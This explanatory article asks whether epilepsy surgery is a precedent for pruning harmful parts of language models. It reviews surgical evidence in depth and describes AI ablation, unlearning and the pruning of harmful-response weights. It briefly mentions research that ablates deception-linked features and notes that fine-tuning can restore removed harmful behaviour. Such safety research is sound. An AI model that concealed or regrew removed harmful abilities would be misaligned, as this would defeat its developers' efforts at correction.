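# Is epilepsy surgery a precedent for removing a harmful part of a neural network?

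## What would it mean for epilepsy surgery to be a precedent?

Epilepsy surgery removes, destroys or disconnects brain tissue to stop a person's seizures. Surgeons offer it mainly to people whose seizures start in one part of the brain and continue despite medication. Many of these patients stop having seizures afterwards, but some lose part of their memory, vision, speech or movement. Researchers have begun to try something that looks similar on large language models, the neural networks behind AI chatbots. They search a trained network for the numbers responsible for a harmful behaviour, such as writing malware on request, and set those numbers to zero. Whether epilepsy surgery is a precedent for this depends both on facts about brains and networks and on what "precedent" means.

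### Focal epilepsy and its operations

Epilepsy is a chronic brain disease that causes recurrent seizures. Around 50 million people have it, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Epilepsy* (2024). In a seizure, a group of brain cells discharges excessively, with effects that range from a brief lapse of attention to prolonged convulsions. Surgery depends on where the discharge starts. *A practical guide to the updated seizure classification 2025* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025) defines focal seizures as "originating within networks limited to one hemisphere". Generalized seizures start within networks that span both hemispheres and engage them rapidly. Each type of focal seizure has a consistent starting point, which gives the surgeon a target. That target is not always small, since the network may sit in one discrete spot or spread widely through its hemisphere.

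The WHO estimates that up to 70% of people with epilepsy could become seizure-free with medicines. The International League Against Epilepsy calls the disease drug-resistant when two suitable, tolerated drug regimens have failed to stop seizures lastingly. About one-third of patients have drug-resistant epilepsy, according to *Perils and progress in epilepsy surgery utilization* (Englot, 2026). A third drug rarely helps them, because the chance of remission after two failures is below 10%, according to *Getting the best outcomes from epilepsy surgery* (Vakharia, Duncan and colleagues, 2018). In the surgical cohorts that Englot reviews, patients whose seizures persist die at roughly five times the expected rate, while the mortality of seizure-free patients approaches that of the general population.

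In a focal resection, the surgeon cuts out the tissue that starts the seizures. The most common version removes the front of one temporal lobe, at the side of the head. Vakharia and colleagues describe removing up to 4.5 cm of outer cortex, measured from the tip of the lobe, along with the amygdala, the hippocampus (which is essential for forming new memories) and some neighbouring tissue. Elsewhere in the cortex, surgeons usually decide what to remove based on the patient's scans and electrical recordings, and nearby language or movement areas limit how much they can take out. Their target is the epileptogenic zone, the cortex they must remove or disconnect to stop the seizures. They can confirm that they found it only if the seizures stop.

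Laser ablation destroys the target with heat. The surgeon passes a probe through a small opening in the skull and watches the tissue's temperature on a live MRI scan while the laser burns a zone 5 to 20 mm across. Recovery is shorter than after open surgery because the wound is smaller. The evidence is weaker, because no randomized trial has compared the laser with resection or medication. *New insights from MRI-guided laser interstitial thermal therapy for refractory epilepsy* (Quispe-Vicuña, Terry and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 16 systematic reviews of the technique and rated the certainty of their findings as very low.

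Hemispherectomy treats seizures that arise across much of one hemisphere. Some surgeons once took out half of the brain, as the name suggests. Sharma, Rammo and colleagues (2024), in *Disconnective hemispherotomy*, regard every version of the operation as a disconnection that spares more or less tissue. In hemispherotomy, the version they describe, surgeons remove some structures and cut the fibres that join the rest of the hemisphere to the brain. The operation causes paralysis of the opposite side of the body and the loss of half of the visual field, though *Subacute Degeneration of Fibers After Vertical Parasagittal Hemispherotomy* adds that patients who already have such deficits have less to lose. The operation makes up some 20–40% of epilepsy surgery in children, according to *Treatment of pediatric epilepsy*.

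### Weights, and the ways to change them

A neural network is made of simple units that multiply the numbers they receive by weights, add the results and pass on the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The trained weights then determine how the network behaves. A modern language model has billions of weights, but six are enough to show what removing a part involves.

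Imagine a network that chooses between a rude and a helpful reply to a customer's message. It receives two numbers: *c* is 1 if the message contains a complaint and 0 if not, and *q* is 1 if the message contains a question. It has two units in the middle, *u* and *v*, and computes a score for each reply:

- *u* = *c*
- *v* = *c* + *q*
- rude score = 3*u* + *v*
- helpful score = 2*v*

The customer gets the type of reply with the higher score. A plain question scores 1 for rude and 2 for helpful, so the customer gets help. A complaint scores 4 for rude and 2 for helpful, so the customer gets an insult.

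Ablation means switching off a component of a network to see what changes. Surgeons use the same word for destroying tissue. In language models the component is often an attention head, a part that carries information between words. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual "knockout", in which the researcher sets the head's output to zero at every position in the text. Switching off *u* in the toy network makes the helpful score always twice the rude one, so every customer gets help. Switching off *v* instead removes a wanted ability and leaves the harm in place, because both scores are zero for plain questions, which get no answer, while complaints still draw insults.

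The unit *u* and the weights on either side of it form a subnetwork, a subset of the network that supports a particular behaviour. Pruning makes the subnetwork's ablation permanent by setting weights to zero, and here, changing the 3 to a 0 is enough. Fine-tuning means training a finished network further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose someone fine-tunes the pruned network on rude answers to complaints while holding the pruned weight at zero. Training can then raise the weight between *v* and the rude score from 1 to 3. The network would again insult people who complain, and would now also insult people who only ask a question.

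Unlearning is the broader term for changing a trained model so that it no longer has some knowledge or ability, by pruning, fine-tuning or other means. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the training data and *D<sub>f</sub>* the data the model should forget. Because training involves chance, *A* yields a probability distribution over possible sets of weights. Under a strict standard, unlearning is exact if the altered weights follow the same distribution as *A*(*D* \ *D<sub>f</sub>*), the weights produced by training without the unwanted data. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that this standard often cannot be applied to language models, since an ability may derive from records that nobody can identify. They also distinguish removal from behavioural suppression, which blocks an output but leaves its source potentially recoverable.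 Epilepsy medication is roughly comparable to suppression, since it can control seizures for years while their source remains in place.

### The premises

The case for taking a harmful part out of a working system rests on five premises, whether the system is a brain or a network:

1. The harm has a local source.
2. Someone can find that source.
3. Someone can remove it.
4. The losses that follow are bounded and worth bearing.
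5. What remains compensates for the wanted functions and does not restore the harm.

If all five hold, the removal leaves the system better off, and the improvement lasts. Epilepsy surgery is offered as evidence that all five can hold at once.

Under the premise about losses, whether a loss is worth bearing depends on the alternatives, and a patient for whom two drugs have failed has poor ones. The developer of a language model can retrain it, filter its outputs or decline to release it, so a loss that a patient would sensibly accept might not be worth accepting in a model. The size of the loss depends heavily on what the removed part was still doing. Vakharia and colleagues report that the risk of cognitive decline is low when surgeons resect tissue that no longer works properly and high when they resect working tissue.

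The last premise is probably the hardest to satisfy, because its two requirements can conflict. Compensation requires functional reserve, the capacity of the remaining system to do what the removed part did. But a system that can rebuild a wanted function may also be able to rebuild the unwanted one, as the toy network did. So the brain or network must adapt in a way that favours the functions people want to keep, and there must be some reason why it does.

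### The comparison in researchers' own words

AI researchers themselves draw comparisons with brain damage, though not always with surgery in mind. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) prune weights that support harmful answers and call their approach "Analogous to lesion studies in neuroscience". A lesion study infers what a part of the brain does from what people lose when it is damaged. It aims to produce knowledge, whereas surgery aims to help the patient. Orgad and colleagues likewise present their method as a way to study how models work, which may inform later safety measures. They also caution that if removing certain weights weakens a behaviour, those weights were necessary for it but may not be the whole mechanism.

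One of the lesion studies they cite is a 1957 report on surgical patients. In it, the surgeon William Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described ten people after temporal lobe resections, among them Henry Molaison, long known only as H.M. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* recounts his case. Drugs had failed to control his epilepsy, and electrical recordings showed diffuse activity on both sides of the brain with no focus. Scoville had noticed by chance that removing inner parts of the temporal lobe reduced seizures in two psychiatric patients, and he operated on both sides of Molaison's brain. The seizures eased. Molaison could hold on to information for about 30 seconds but could no longer turn it into lasting memories. Tests after the operation found no deficit in his perception, reasoning or abstract thinking, according to *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal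 memory function*.

In this case, the seizures diminished although nobody had found a local source, so a fall in harmful behaviour after pruning a network does not by itself show that researchers located its origin. An examiner who tested only the patient's reasoning and perception would also have missed the catastrophic damage from the surgery.

In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) repeatedly ablates features linked to deception in a small language model. Kapelko calls this "neurosurgery", in quotation marks, and doubts that it works. The doubt reflects an old dispute about how concepts are represented. On the localized view, a small, identifiable set of components represents a complex concept, so a precise cut could remove it. On the distributed view, the concept arises from the interaction of many units that also do other work. If the distributed view is right about harmful behaviour,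 the first premise of the argument from surgery is false.

Other researchers damage networks for nearly the opposite reason to a surgeon's, since they aim to impair an ability that a surgeon would try to preserve. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) continues a practice, dating back at least to the 1990s, of breaking parts of a model to reproduce a human language disorder. Such work can still show whether brains and networks fail in similar ways, and *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) proposes human stroke damage as the standard for comparison. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) is more cautious and treats the result of a lesion as a stress test of the model, which may not reveal what the damaged part normally does.

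### Three senses of "precedent"

Someone who calls epilepsy surgery a precedent may mean that it is an existence proof, showing that a densely connected system that learns can lose a harmful part and go on working. This modest claim rebuts the view that such a removal is impossible in principle, and one kind of operation that works is enough to support it, even if many others fail. Supporting it requires a fair comparison with patients who did not have surgery, since some patients might have improved without it, and a full account of what the surgical patients lost. Englot lists three randomized trials that compare surgery with continued medication, two in temporal lobe epilepsy and one in children with various forms of the disease. This evidence does not show that the harmful behaviour of any particular model is located in one place. A successful removal in a network would also be a better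 existence proof for networks than any number of operations on people.

Others may want a basis for prediction. Surgeons can say something in advance about who is likely to lose memory or speech, and if their knowledge carried over, a developer could use it to forecast the side effects of pruning. This would require much stronger evidence. Researchers would have to measure corresponding quantities in both systems (such as how much useful work the part to be removed still does) and show that these relate to the losses in the same way, preferably for the same underlying reason. The most convincing test would be to derive a forecast from surgical data and write it down before the pruning starts. A general likeness between damaged brains and damaged models is much weaker evidence. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, some lesioned models resemble some groups of patients more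 than others, but a match in diagnosis can hide large differences in how often symptoms occur, their mixture, and which ones tend to appear together.

Epilepsy surgery may also serve as a guide to procedure, including how to choose cases, test before and after, and follow up. These practices can transfer even if brain tissue and network weights have almost nothing in common. Borrowing a step requires evidence that it improves decisions or outcomes in surgery, and a reason for it that also applies to networks. For example, epilepsy centres test memory and language before they operate because the scores help them estimate how well the tissue to be removed works and how well the rest of the brain could compensate for its loss. They need long follow-up because some patients who stop having seizures relapse over the next 10 to 20 years.

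Machine unlearning has begun to develop similar requirements of its own. Xu and colleagues ask for six kinds of evidence behind a claim of removal:

- efficacy: the target's influence has fallen
- specificity: unrelated information is intact
- utility: the model keeps its other capabilities
- robustness: the target resists attempts to recover it
- persistence: it stays away after later updates and use
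- completeness: the tests cover every component and route that the removal was supposed to reach

A surgeon would recognise most of this list. But some surgical caution exists only because surgeons can't put back the tissue they remove, and a developer who has kept a copy of the original weights has much less reason for it.

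## How do surgeons choose what to remove, and how often do the seizures stop?

A surgical team cannot see directly where a patient's seizures start, so it infers the location from several kinds of evidence and usually operates only if the evidence agrees. Even so, 30–40% of patients still have seizures after a resection, according to *The Concept of Drug-Resistant Epileptogenic Zone* (Zhang and Kwan, 2019).

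### From the first interview to electrodes in the brain

The work-up starts with a detailed description of the seizures, because the symptoms reflect the part of the brain involved. In temporal lobe epilepsy, patients may first notice a strange taste, smell or feeling while still fully aware (Wiebe, Blume and colleagues, 2001, *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Surgery for Temporal-Lobe Epilepsy*). This warning, called an aura, is itself a small seizure. In a larger seizure, the patient loses awareness, typically stares without moving, and may smack their lips or pick at objects.

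The team then uses electroencephalography (EEG), recording the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Patients stay in hospital and are filmed until they have had some seizures, so that the team can match what the body does to what the electrodes record. The skull blurs the signal, and a discharge deep in the brain may not show up. Bosl, Leviton and Loddenkemper (2021), in *Prediction of Seizure Recurrence. A Note of Caution*, mention intensive-care patients in whom electrodes within the cortex detected a much higher percentage of seizures than electrodes on the scalp.

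Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) may reveal a lesion, meaning a structural abnormality such as a scar, a tumour or a malformed patch of cortex. If the MRI looks normal or conflicts with the EEG, the team can add other scans. *Long-term survival after adult epilepsy surgery* (Fiore, de Tisi and colleagues, 2025) lists those used at a large London centre. Some map how much glucose the tissue consumes, others map blood flow during a seizure, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Psychologists also test memory and language, since a specific weakness can suggest which part of the brain works poorly.

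When these results leave the source in doubt, surgeons place electrodes inside the skull. Some are thin probes that pass into the brain, while others are strips or grids that lie on its surface. Each electrode records only from the tissue around it, so the team needs a good guess about the source before deciding where to put the electrodes. About one in five of the 1,062 patients in the London cohort needed them, compared with 34 of 47 in a frontal lobe series from the same hospital, described in *Thalamostriatal disconnection underpins long-term seizure freedom in frontal lobe epilepsy surgery* (Giampiccolo, Binding and colleagues, 2023).

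Doctors can also use these electrodes to send a brief pulse into one part of the brain and record the responses elsewhere, which shows how strongly one area influences another. *Cortico-cortical evoked potentials* (Qiang, Norris and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to locate the source of seizures this way. In one study of 40 patients, operations went better when surgeons had removed all the areas that gave delayed or repeated responses. But research groups have not agreed on a standard way to deliver the pulses or analyse the responses.

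The team also has to find out what the suspect tissue does. Functional MRI shows which areas become active while the patient speaks or moves a hand. Surgeons can also apply longer bursts of current to a small area, and if the patient can no longer speak, they try to spare that area. In the Wada test, doctors inject a barbiturate into the artery that supplies one hemisphere and test language and memory while that hemisphere is anaesthetised. The Wada test is probably the closest surgeons come to ablation as AI researchers practise it, since the effect is temporary.

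Wiebe and colleagues gave the Wada test to patients who had poor memory on both sides of the brain or on the side opposite the seizures. They did not operate if memory was adequate on the side of the seizures and poor on the opposite side. Removing such a patient's better hippocampus could cause amnesia like Henry Molaison's.

### Lesion, seizure onset zone and epileptogenic zone

Surgeons need to remove the epileptogenic zone, which, in the definition that Qiang and colleagues use, includes no more cortex than needed to stop the seizures. This zone may differ from both the lesion, which is what the scan shows, and the seizure onset zone, where the electrodes record the first signs of a seizure.

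The epileptogenic zone can be smaller or larger than the lesion, as Jehi and Braun (2021) explain in *Does etiology really matter for epilepsy surgery outcome?*. When a malformation covers several lobes, removing only part of it can stop the seizures. When a patient has a cluster of abnormal blood vessels in the temporal lobe, the chances of stopping the seizures improve if the surgeon also removes the hippocampus. In malformed cortex, a microscope often reveals abnormal tissue beyond the border visible on MRI. The seizure onset zone can mislead for another reason. If a discharge begins where there is no electrode, the recording will show it starting at the first electrode it reaches.

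In 1966, researchers introduced the idea of an epileptogenic zone, meaning the region that generates and organizes seizures, as shown by electrodes in the brain. The current definition instead depends on what would happen after an operation. In *Estimation of brain network ictogenicity predicts outcome from epilepsy surgery*, Goodfellow, Rummel and colleagues (2016) point out that this makes the definition retrospective, and Bosl and colleagues call it tautological. If the seizures stop, doctors infer that the zone lay within the tissue they removed or disconnected, and if the seizures continue, they infer that at least some of it lay outside that tissue. Before the operation, doctors have only features that tend to accompany the zone, and Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the concept does not help to predict the best surgical strategy.

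When an operation stops the seizures, the surgeon knows that enough tissue was removed, but not exactly which tissue had to be. Removing half as much might also have worked, and the surgeon can't put tissue back to test this.

A further difficulty is that most patients keep taking medication after surgery. Zhang and Kwan describe a study of 766 children who tried to stop their drugs after becoming seizure-free. Of 87 who relapsed and resumed medication, 61 regained control, although drugs had failed to control their epilepsy before the operation. Zhang and Kwan hypothesize that surgeons had removed the part of the zone that resisted drugs and left another part that responded to them, but nobody can yet identify the drug-resistant part. If they are right, some operations that seem to have removed the whole zone only removed enough for drugs to suppress the rest.

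### The network view

On a rival view, seizures arise from interactions between brain regions, so looking for a single region that causes them may be a mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate this with simulated networks of six regions. Each region can switch between normal activity and epileptic discharges, and can trigger discharges in the regions it connects to.

Let *B* be the share of time that the intact network spends in discharges, and let *B<sub>i</sub>* be the share after cutting every connection of region *i*. The further *B<sub>i</sub>* falls below *B*, the more region *i* contributes to the seizures. The researchers adjust the overall connection strength so that *B* is 0.5, which makes any change easy to measure.

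In one network, all six regions discharge, but two of them contribute far more than the rest. Another network also has six identical regions and differs only in its connections. Three of its regions discharge, but five contribute substantially, including three that never discharge. A surgeon who removed only the regions that discharge in recordings would miss those three. Goodfellow and colleagues then return to the first network and make one region abnormally excitable. The contributions spread over more of the network instead of concentrating in that region, because it now drives a loop that passes through three others.

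They also built such models from the electrode recordings of 16 patients who had already had surgery. For each patient, they computed how much the operation should have reduced discharges. This figure separated good outcomes from poor ones with a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.80. According to the models, removing randomly chosen regions would have worked better than the real operation in three of the five patients who had not improved. But because only five patients had poor outcomes, classifying one of them differently would change the specificity by 20 percentage points.

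Qiang and colleagues report only a weak correlation between how much of the seizure-onset zone surgeons remove and how good the results are, although removing more should help if a local zone causes the seizures. In one group of children, surgeons removed 25% to 100% of the electrode sites where seizures began. About 68% of the children became free of disabling seizures, and the proportion removed did not correlate with the outcome.

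Zhang and Kwan cite a meta-analysis that gives the local view more support. Of 1,716 patients with complete resections, 74% had good outcomes, compared with 56% of 1,297 patients with incomplete ones. "Complete" meant removing the whole lesion visible on MRI in some studies, and removing all the tissue with abnormal electrical activity in others. The two groups probably also differed before surgery, since surgeons are more likely to leave abnormal tissue behind when it is diffuse or lies next to language or movement areas. Still, the 18-point gap suggests that the choice of target matters, although more than half of the incomplete resections also succeeded.

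Giampiccolo and colleagues tested the network view on their 47 frontal lobe patients. Three years after surgery, 25 were seizure-free, and the volume of tissue removed did not differ detectably between them and the other 22. The researchers also estimated which nerve fibres each operation had cut. Cutting the anterior thalamic radiation, a bundle that links the front of the cortex to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, was associated with staying seizure-free. Seizures had returned in only 2 of the 16 patients in whom it was cut, compared with 20 of the 31 in whom it was intact. At five years the figures were 2 of 10 and 17 of 23. Fibres between the cortex and the striatum, another deep structure, showed a similar pattern.

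The surgeons had not set out to cut these fibres. An operation severs them only if it reaches certain parts of the frontal lobe, so the result may partly reflect where the patients' seizures began. The main estimates also rely on fibre maps from 20 healthy people. Among the 17 patients who had their own fibre scans, the seizure-free group had lost an average of 41% of the bundle, compared with 16% for the others, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

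Giampiccolo and colleagues found an association between the disconnection and seizure freedom only in patients whose lesion the surgeon had completely removed. Their data therefore do not favour replacing local removal with disconnection. They are consistent with a local abnormality starting the seizures and a wider network helping them return.

The first premise of the argument from surgery is that the harm has a local source. If a network generates the seizures instead, a limited operation can still end them, provided that the network depends on some part the surgeon can reach. A weaker form of the argument can therefore still hold, in which success shows that there was a good place to cut, but not that the disease was located there.

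### The randomized trial

The best evidence that resection works comes from the trial by Wiebe and colleagues, the first to randomize patients between epilepsy surgery and continued medication. It ran in London, Ontario, from 1996 to 2000. The team screened 92 people with poorly controlled temporal lobe epilepsy, found 86 eligible and enrolled 80, with 40 in each group. All were at least 16 years old and had averaged at least one seizure a month in the previous year despite taking two or more drugs.

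The hospital normally kept patients on a waiting list for a year before their inpatient tests. The medical group waited that year, while doctors saw them every three months and adjusted their drugs. The surgical group had the tests within 48 hours of randomization and, if they still qualified, an operation within four weeks. Both groups kept taking medication, so the trial compares surgery plus drugs with drugs alone. Patients were randomized before the inpatient tests because pilot studies had shown that neither patients nor doctors would accept randomization afterward.

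The surgeons performed the usual temporal lobe resection, except that on the side not dominant for language they could remove up to 6.5 cm of outer cortex instead of 4.5 cm. Patients knew whether they had had brain surgery, so Wiebe and colleagues blinded the assessment instead. Patients described every seizure-like event in a diary. The team removed anything that could identify the patient, and two outside specialists then decided which events were seizures. Other specialists, also blinded, judged whether each patient's drug treatment was adequate.

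After one year, 58% of the surgical group and 8% of the medical group had been free of seizures that impair awareness. The figures were 38% and 3% when auras were counted too. These differences of 50 and 35 percentage points mean that one more patient becomes free of seizures that impair awareness for every two who have surgery (1 ÷ 0.50 = 2), and one more becomes free of all seizures for about every three (1 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.9).

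These percentages include everyone in the surgical group, even the four who never had the operation. One declined it, two had conflicting test results, and one had no seizures during the hospital stay. Among the 36 who had surgery, 64% were free of seizures that impair awareness and 42% were free of all seizures. Patients whose seizures continued had seizures about as severe as those in the medical group.

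Patients reported better quality of life after surgery, but they knew which treatment they had received. At one year, 56% of the surgical group and 39% of the medical group were working or studying, though in a trial this small the difference could easily be due to chance. Depression was about equally common in both groups. One patient in the medical group died suddenly, and nobody in the surgical group died.

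Wiebe and colleagues count four patients with adverse effects of surgery. One had a small stroke that altered sensation in the thigh, and another had a wound infection. In the other two, verbal memory declined enough to interfere with their work. Twenty-two patients, 55% of the surgical group and 61% of those who had the operation, lost part of their upper field of vision. Wiebe and colleagues expected this loss and did not count it as an adverse effect, because it caused no symptoms. Counting it would raise the complication rate from 10% to more than half, so a developer who prunes a model would need to decide just as explicitly which losses count.

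In a later trial in children, which Zhang and Kwan cite, 77% were seizure-free a year after surgery, against 7% on medication alone. Few patients in either trial's medication group became seizure-free, which largely rules out the possibility that the surgical patients would have recovered anyway. The trials are therefore good evidence that surgery can stop seizures, at least for the first year and in patients whom specialists have carefully selected.

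### Outcomes by type of tissue

After a resection, pathologists examine the tissue under a microscope. Jehi and Braun summarize the largest study of how what pathologists find relates to the outcome, which covered 9,147 patients from 18 European countries. The researchers knew the two-year outcome for 8,191 of them. They counted the surgery as a success if patients had no disabling seizures, even if they still had auras.

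| What the pathologist found | Free of disabling seizures at two years |
|---|---|
| Low-grade tumour associated with epilepsy | 77.5% |
| Vascular malformation | 74.0% |
| Hippocampal sclerosis (cell loss and scarring in the hippocampus) | 71.5% |
| No lesion | 53.5% |
| Other malformation of cortical development | 52.3% |
| Mild malformation, or focal cortical dysplasia type I (subtly disordered cortex) | 50.0% |

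One explanation is that some abnormalities are easier to see. Tumours and hippocampal sclerosis usually show up on MRI with a clear edge, so the surgeon knows where to cut, but subtle malformations often have no visible border. Jehi and Braun find this explanation plausible because the exact diagnosis usually no longer predicts the outcome once researchers account for other factors, although whether the tissue is abnormal still matters. They add that visibility is probably only part of the explanation, since the abnormal tissue can extend beyond what the scan shows.

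About half of the patients without a lesion became free of disabling seizures. Surgery can therefore succeed without a structural abnormality to target, though less reliably. This is somewhat encouraging for work on neural networks, where a harmful subnetwork consists of ordinary weights and researchers can identify it only by what it does.

### Relapse after five years or more

According to Jehi and Braun, 60–80% of patients are free of seizures one to two years after resection, and 40–50% are after ten years. For frontal lobe operations, Giampiccolo and colleagues cite lower rates of about 50% at one year and less than 30% in the long term.

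In recent cohorts, the long-term success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Taylor, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Imaging Database for Epilepsy And Surgery (IDEAS)*, published scans and outcomes for 442 patients at the London hospital. One year after surgery, 243 of the 422 patients in their analysis (58%) were completely seizure-free. They also estimated how many stayed completely seizure-free for five years. The rate was lowest for operations outside the temporal lobe, at 44% when surgeons removed a lesion and 42% when they removed a larger part of a lobe. Patients who still had seizures without loss of awareness in the first two years were more likely to relapse into seizures that impaired awareness.

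Fiore and colleagues followed 1,062 patients from the same hospital for a median of 13 years. At the last annual check, 58.7% were seizure-free. That figure covers only the most recent year, so it isn't directly comparable with the lower ten-year rates from other studies. A patient who relapsed for three years and then recovered would be included in the 58.7%, but would count as a failure in a study of uninterrupted seizure freedom. Only 22.5% of the patients had stopped all their epilepsy drugs.

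*Long-term outcomes of epilepsy surgery* (Almeida, Barros and colleagues, 2025) reports on 160 patients in Coimbra, Portugal, at least 15 years after their operations. The researchers classed 57.5% as free of disabling seizures, including people who still had minor seizures and people who had relapsed but had since gone two years without a seizure. In the strictest category, the share was 31.3%. The researchers left out patients who had died within 15 years of surgery or had insufficient records, which may have made the results look better than they were.

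For someone considering surgery, the odds of being seizure-free in any given year, a decade or more after the operation, are probably somewhat better than even. The odds of never having another seizure are clearly worse. The second figure is often the relevant one for a comparison with neural networks, because a patient may gladly accept one seizure in ten years, but a single relapse could be unacceptable if the behaviour is helping someone to build a weapon.

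### Why operations fail

Researchers offer four main explanations for seizures that continue or return:

- The surgeon removed the wrong tissue.
- The surgeon found the right area but left some of it behind.
- The patient had a second source elsewhere, which the work-up missed.
- A new source developed after the operation.

Each explanation corresponds to a different weakness in the argument from surgery. If the target was wrong, surgeons did not find the source. If the resection was incomplete, they did not remove all of it. A second source means the harm was less local than it seemed, and a new source means the remaining brain produced the harm again.

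Doctors often use the timing of a relapse to tell these explanations apart, though timing is weak evidence. According to Giampiccolo and colleagues, researchers generally attribute relapse within the first year to incomplete removal. After that, 5–8% of patients relapse each year up to the fifth year, even when the surgeon had removed the whole lesion, which suggests that the disease process continues. However, a second source may have existed all along and become active only later, and it would then look exactly like a new one. Bosl and colleagues describe recordings from patients whose operations had failed despite complete removal of the presumed zone. Areas next to the resection appeared to be triggering seizures, and some researchers now speak of "potential" onset zones.

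In *MEG abnormalities and mechanisms of surgical failure in neocortical epilepsy*, Owen, Schroeder and colleagues (2023) looked for signs in scans taken before surgery that the operation would fail. They compared the brain activity of 32 patients with that of 70 healthy people. Twelve of the patients were seizure-free a year after surgery. For each brain region and frequency of activity, they computed |*x* − *μ*| / *σ*, where *x* is the patient's value and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation in the healthy group. They used the largest value across frequencies as the measure of how abnormal each region was.

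They then asked how abnormal the removed regions were on average, whether the surgeon had left more abnormal regions behind, and what share of the brain's total abnormality the operation had taken out. One patient's surgeon had removed nearly normal tissue from the right parietal lobe, while the strong abnormalities were in the left frontal lobe. Another patient's surgeon had removed some of the most abnormal tissue, but it accounted for only 6% of the total abnormality. Both patients continued to have seizures.

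The average abnormality of the removed tissue distinguished good outcomes from bad ones fairly well. Given a randomly chosen seizure-free patient and a randomly chosen patient with continuing seizures, it ranks them correctly 80% of the time. The other two measures did so 68% and 64% of the time, and neither result was statistically significant. Owen and colleagues report that 95% of the patients with continuing seizures had at least one warning sign, while 80% of those without any became seizure-free. These percentages imply that only five patients had no warning sign, so eight of the 12 patients whose operations succeeded had at least one. The signs may help explain a failure afterwards, but they would have given false warnings for most of the patients who did well.

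Repeat operations suggest that a piece left behind may not be the only reason surgery fails. Jehi and Braun describe a study of 898 patients in which 69% of those having their first operation were free of disabling seizures two years later, compared with 42% of those with one earlier operation and 33% of those with two or more. If the usual problem were a piece left behind, one might expect second operations to do better than this, although patients who need them are by definition harder cases. Among the 18 patients who had three or more operations, pathologists often found less specific abnormalities, or none, in the later samples. Jehi and Braun suspect that some people have a general, perhaps genetic, susceptibility to seizures that no resection would remove.

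### Planning the operation on a computer model

If a network generates the seizures, a surgeon might do better to try the operation on a model of the patient's brain first. The most developed attempt is the Virtual Epileptic Patient, from a group at Aix-Marseille University that includes Viktor Jirsa and Huifang Wang. *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* describes the method. The researchers use MRI to divide the patient's brain into regions and to estimate the connections between them. They give each region a set of equations that can switch between normal activity and a seizure. Then they estimate how readily each region produces seizures by adjusting the model until it reproduces the seizures that the patient's implanted electrodes recorded.

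In a retrospective test on 53 patients, about 60% of the regions the model flagged were also in the zone that doctors had identified (a precision of 0.6). This measures agreement with the doctors, who are sometimes wrong. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reports that disagreements were more frequent in patients whose surgery had failed. The model may have found tissue that the surgeons should have removed, but the same pattern could appear if the model was less accurate on difficult cases. *An individual data-driven virtual resection model based on epileptic network dynamics* reports another group's retrospective test, which used models built from the MEG recordings of 24 children. The model agreed with the actual result of surgery in 19 of them.

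A French trial called EPINOV should provide better evidence. It randomizes 356 patients aged 12 to 65 into two groups, according to Veeva's *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using virtual epileptic patient software VEP*. Doctors can consult the model when planning the operation for only one of the groups. The trial is open-label, so the doctors know which group each patient is in.

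Jirsa has told MedicalExpo that the trial has finished enrolling and treating patients but still needs a year of follow-up before the final analysis. EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial* reports that Jirsa presented first insights at a 2025 meeting, where Wang described two individual cases. In one, the model indicated that a smaller resection could have stopped the seizures. Nobody can check this in that patient, because the surgeon has already removed the larger piece.

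## Which abilities are lost after a focal resection, and who loses them?

After left temporal lobe surgery, about a third of patients become measurably worse at remembering words, and many find it harder to name things. Patients tend to lose more when the removed tissue still worked well. Other patients improve, including some who get better at naming things after losing part of a frontal lobe.

Psychologists measure these changes by testing patients before and after the operation. For verbal memory, they typically read out a list of 15 words several times and ask the patient to recall it, often again after half an hour. For visual memory, the patient reproduces abstract figures from memory. For naming, the patient names drawings of objects, of which the widely used Boston Naming Test has 60.

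### Reliable change

A person's score varies from day to day, and people often do better the second time they take a test because they have practised. A reliable change is one larger than measurement error and practice would produce. The usual index is:

reliable change = ((*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>) − *p*) / (SD × √(2(1 − *r*)))

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the scores before and after surgery. The practice effect *p* is the average gain of people who take the test twice without an operation in between. SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores differ between people. The reliability *r* is the correlation between first and second scores when nothing about the people has changed. The denominator is the typical size of a difference due to measurement error alone, and it contains a 2 because both scores contain error.

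Suppose a test has a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.8. The error is then 10 × √(2 × 0.2), or about 6.3 points. Of the people whose ability has not changed, 90% will score within about 10.4 points (1.645 times the error) of the expected result. So without a practice effect, a drop must exceed about 10 points to count as a decline at the 90% level. If people normally gain 3 points from practice, a drop of 8 is enough, because it leaves the patient 11 points below the expected result.

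By this standard, 5% of people with no real change will seem to decline, and another 5% will seem to improve. At the less strict 80% level, each figure is 10%.

Researchers do not apply the index consistently. Puntambekar, Koepp and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic survey of the measures used to identify postoperative changes*, reviewed 58 studies of language after temporal lobe surgery. Twenty-five relied on reliable change alone, while about a third used raw scores or compared only group averages. A patient's raw score can stay stable despite a loss if practice with the test offsets it. The measured rate of decline also depends on the choice of test. An American study found naming decline in 26% of patients and a British one in 13.1%, both at the 80% level but with different sets of pictures.

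The tests also cover only part of what patients use language for. Of the 58 studies, 55 tested picture naming and only eight tested comprehension. Some people with temporal lobe epilepsy talk at length while conveying little, which a naming test would not detect. It is unclear how surgery affects this. Most of the studies stopped following patients within two years.

### Losses after temporal lobe surgery

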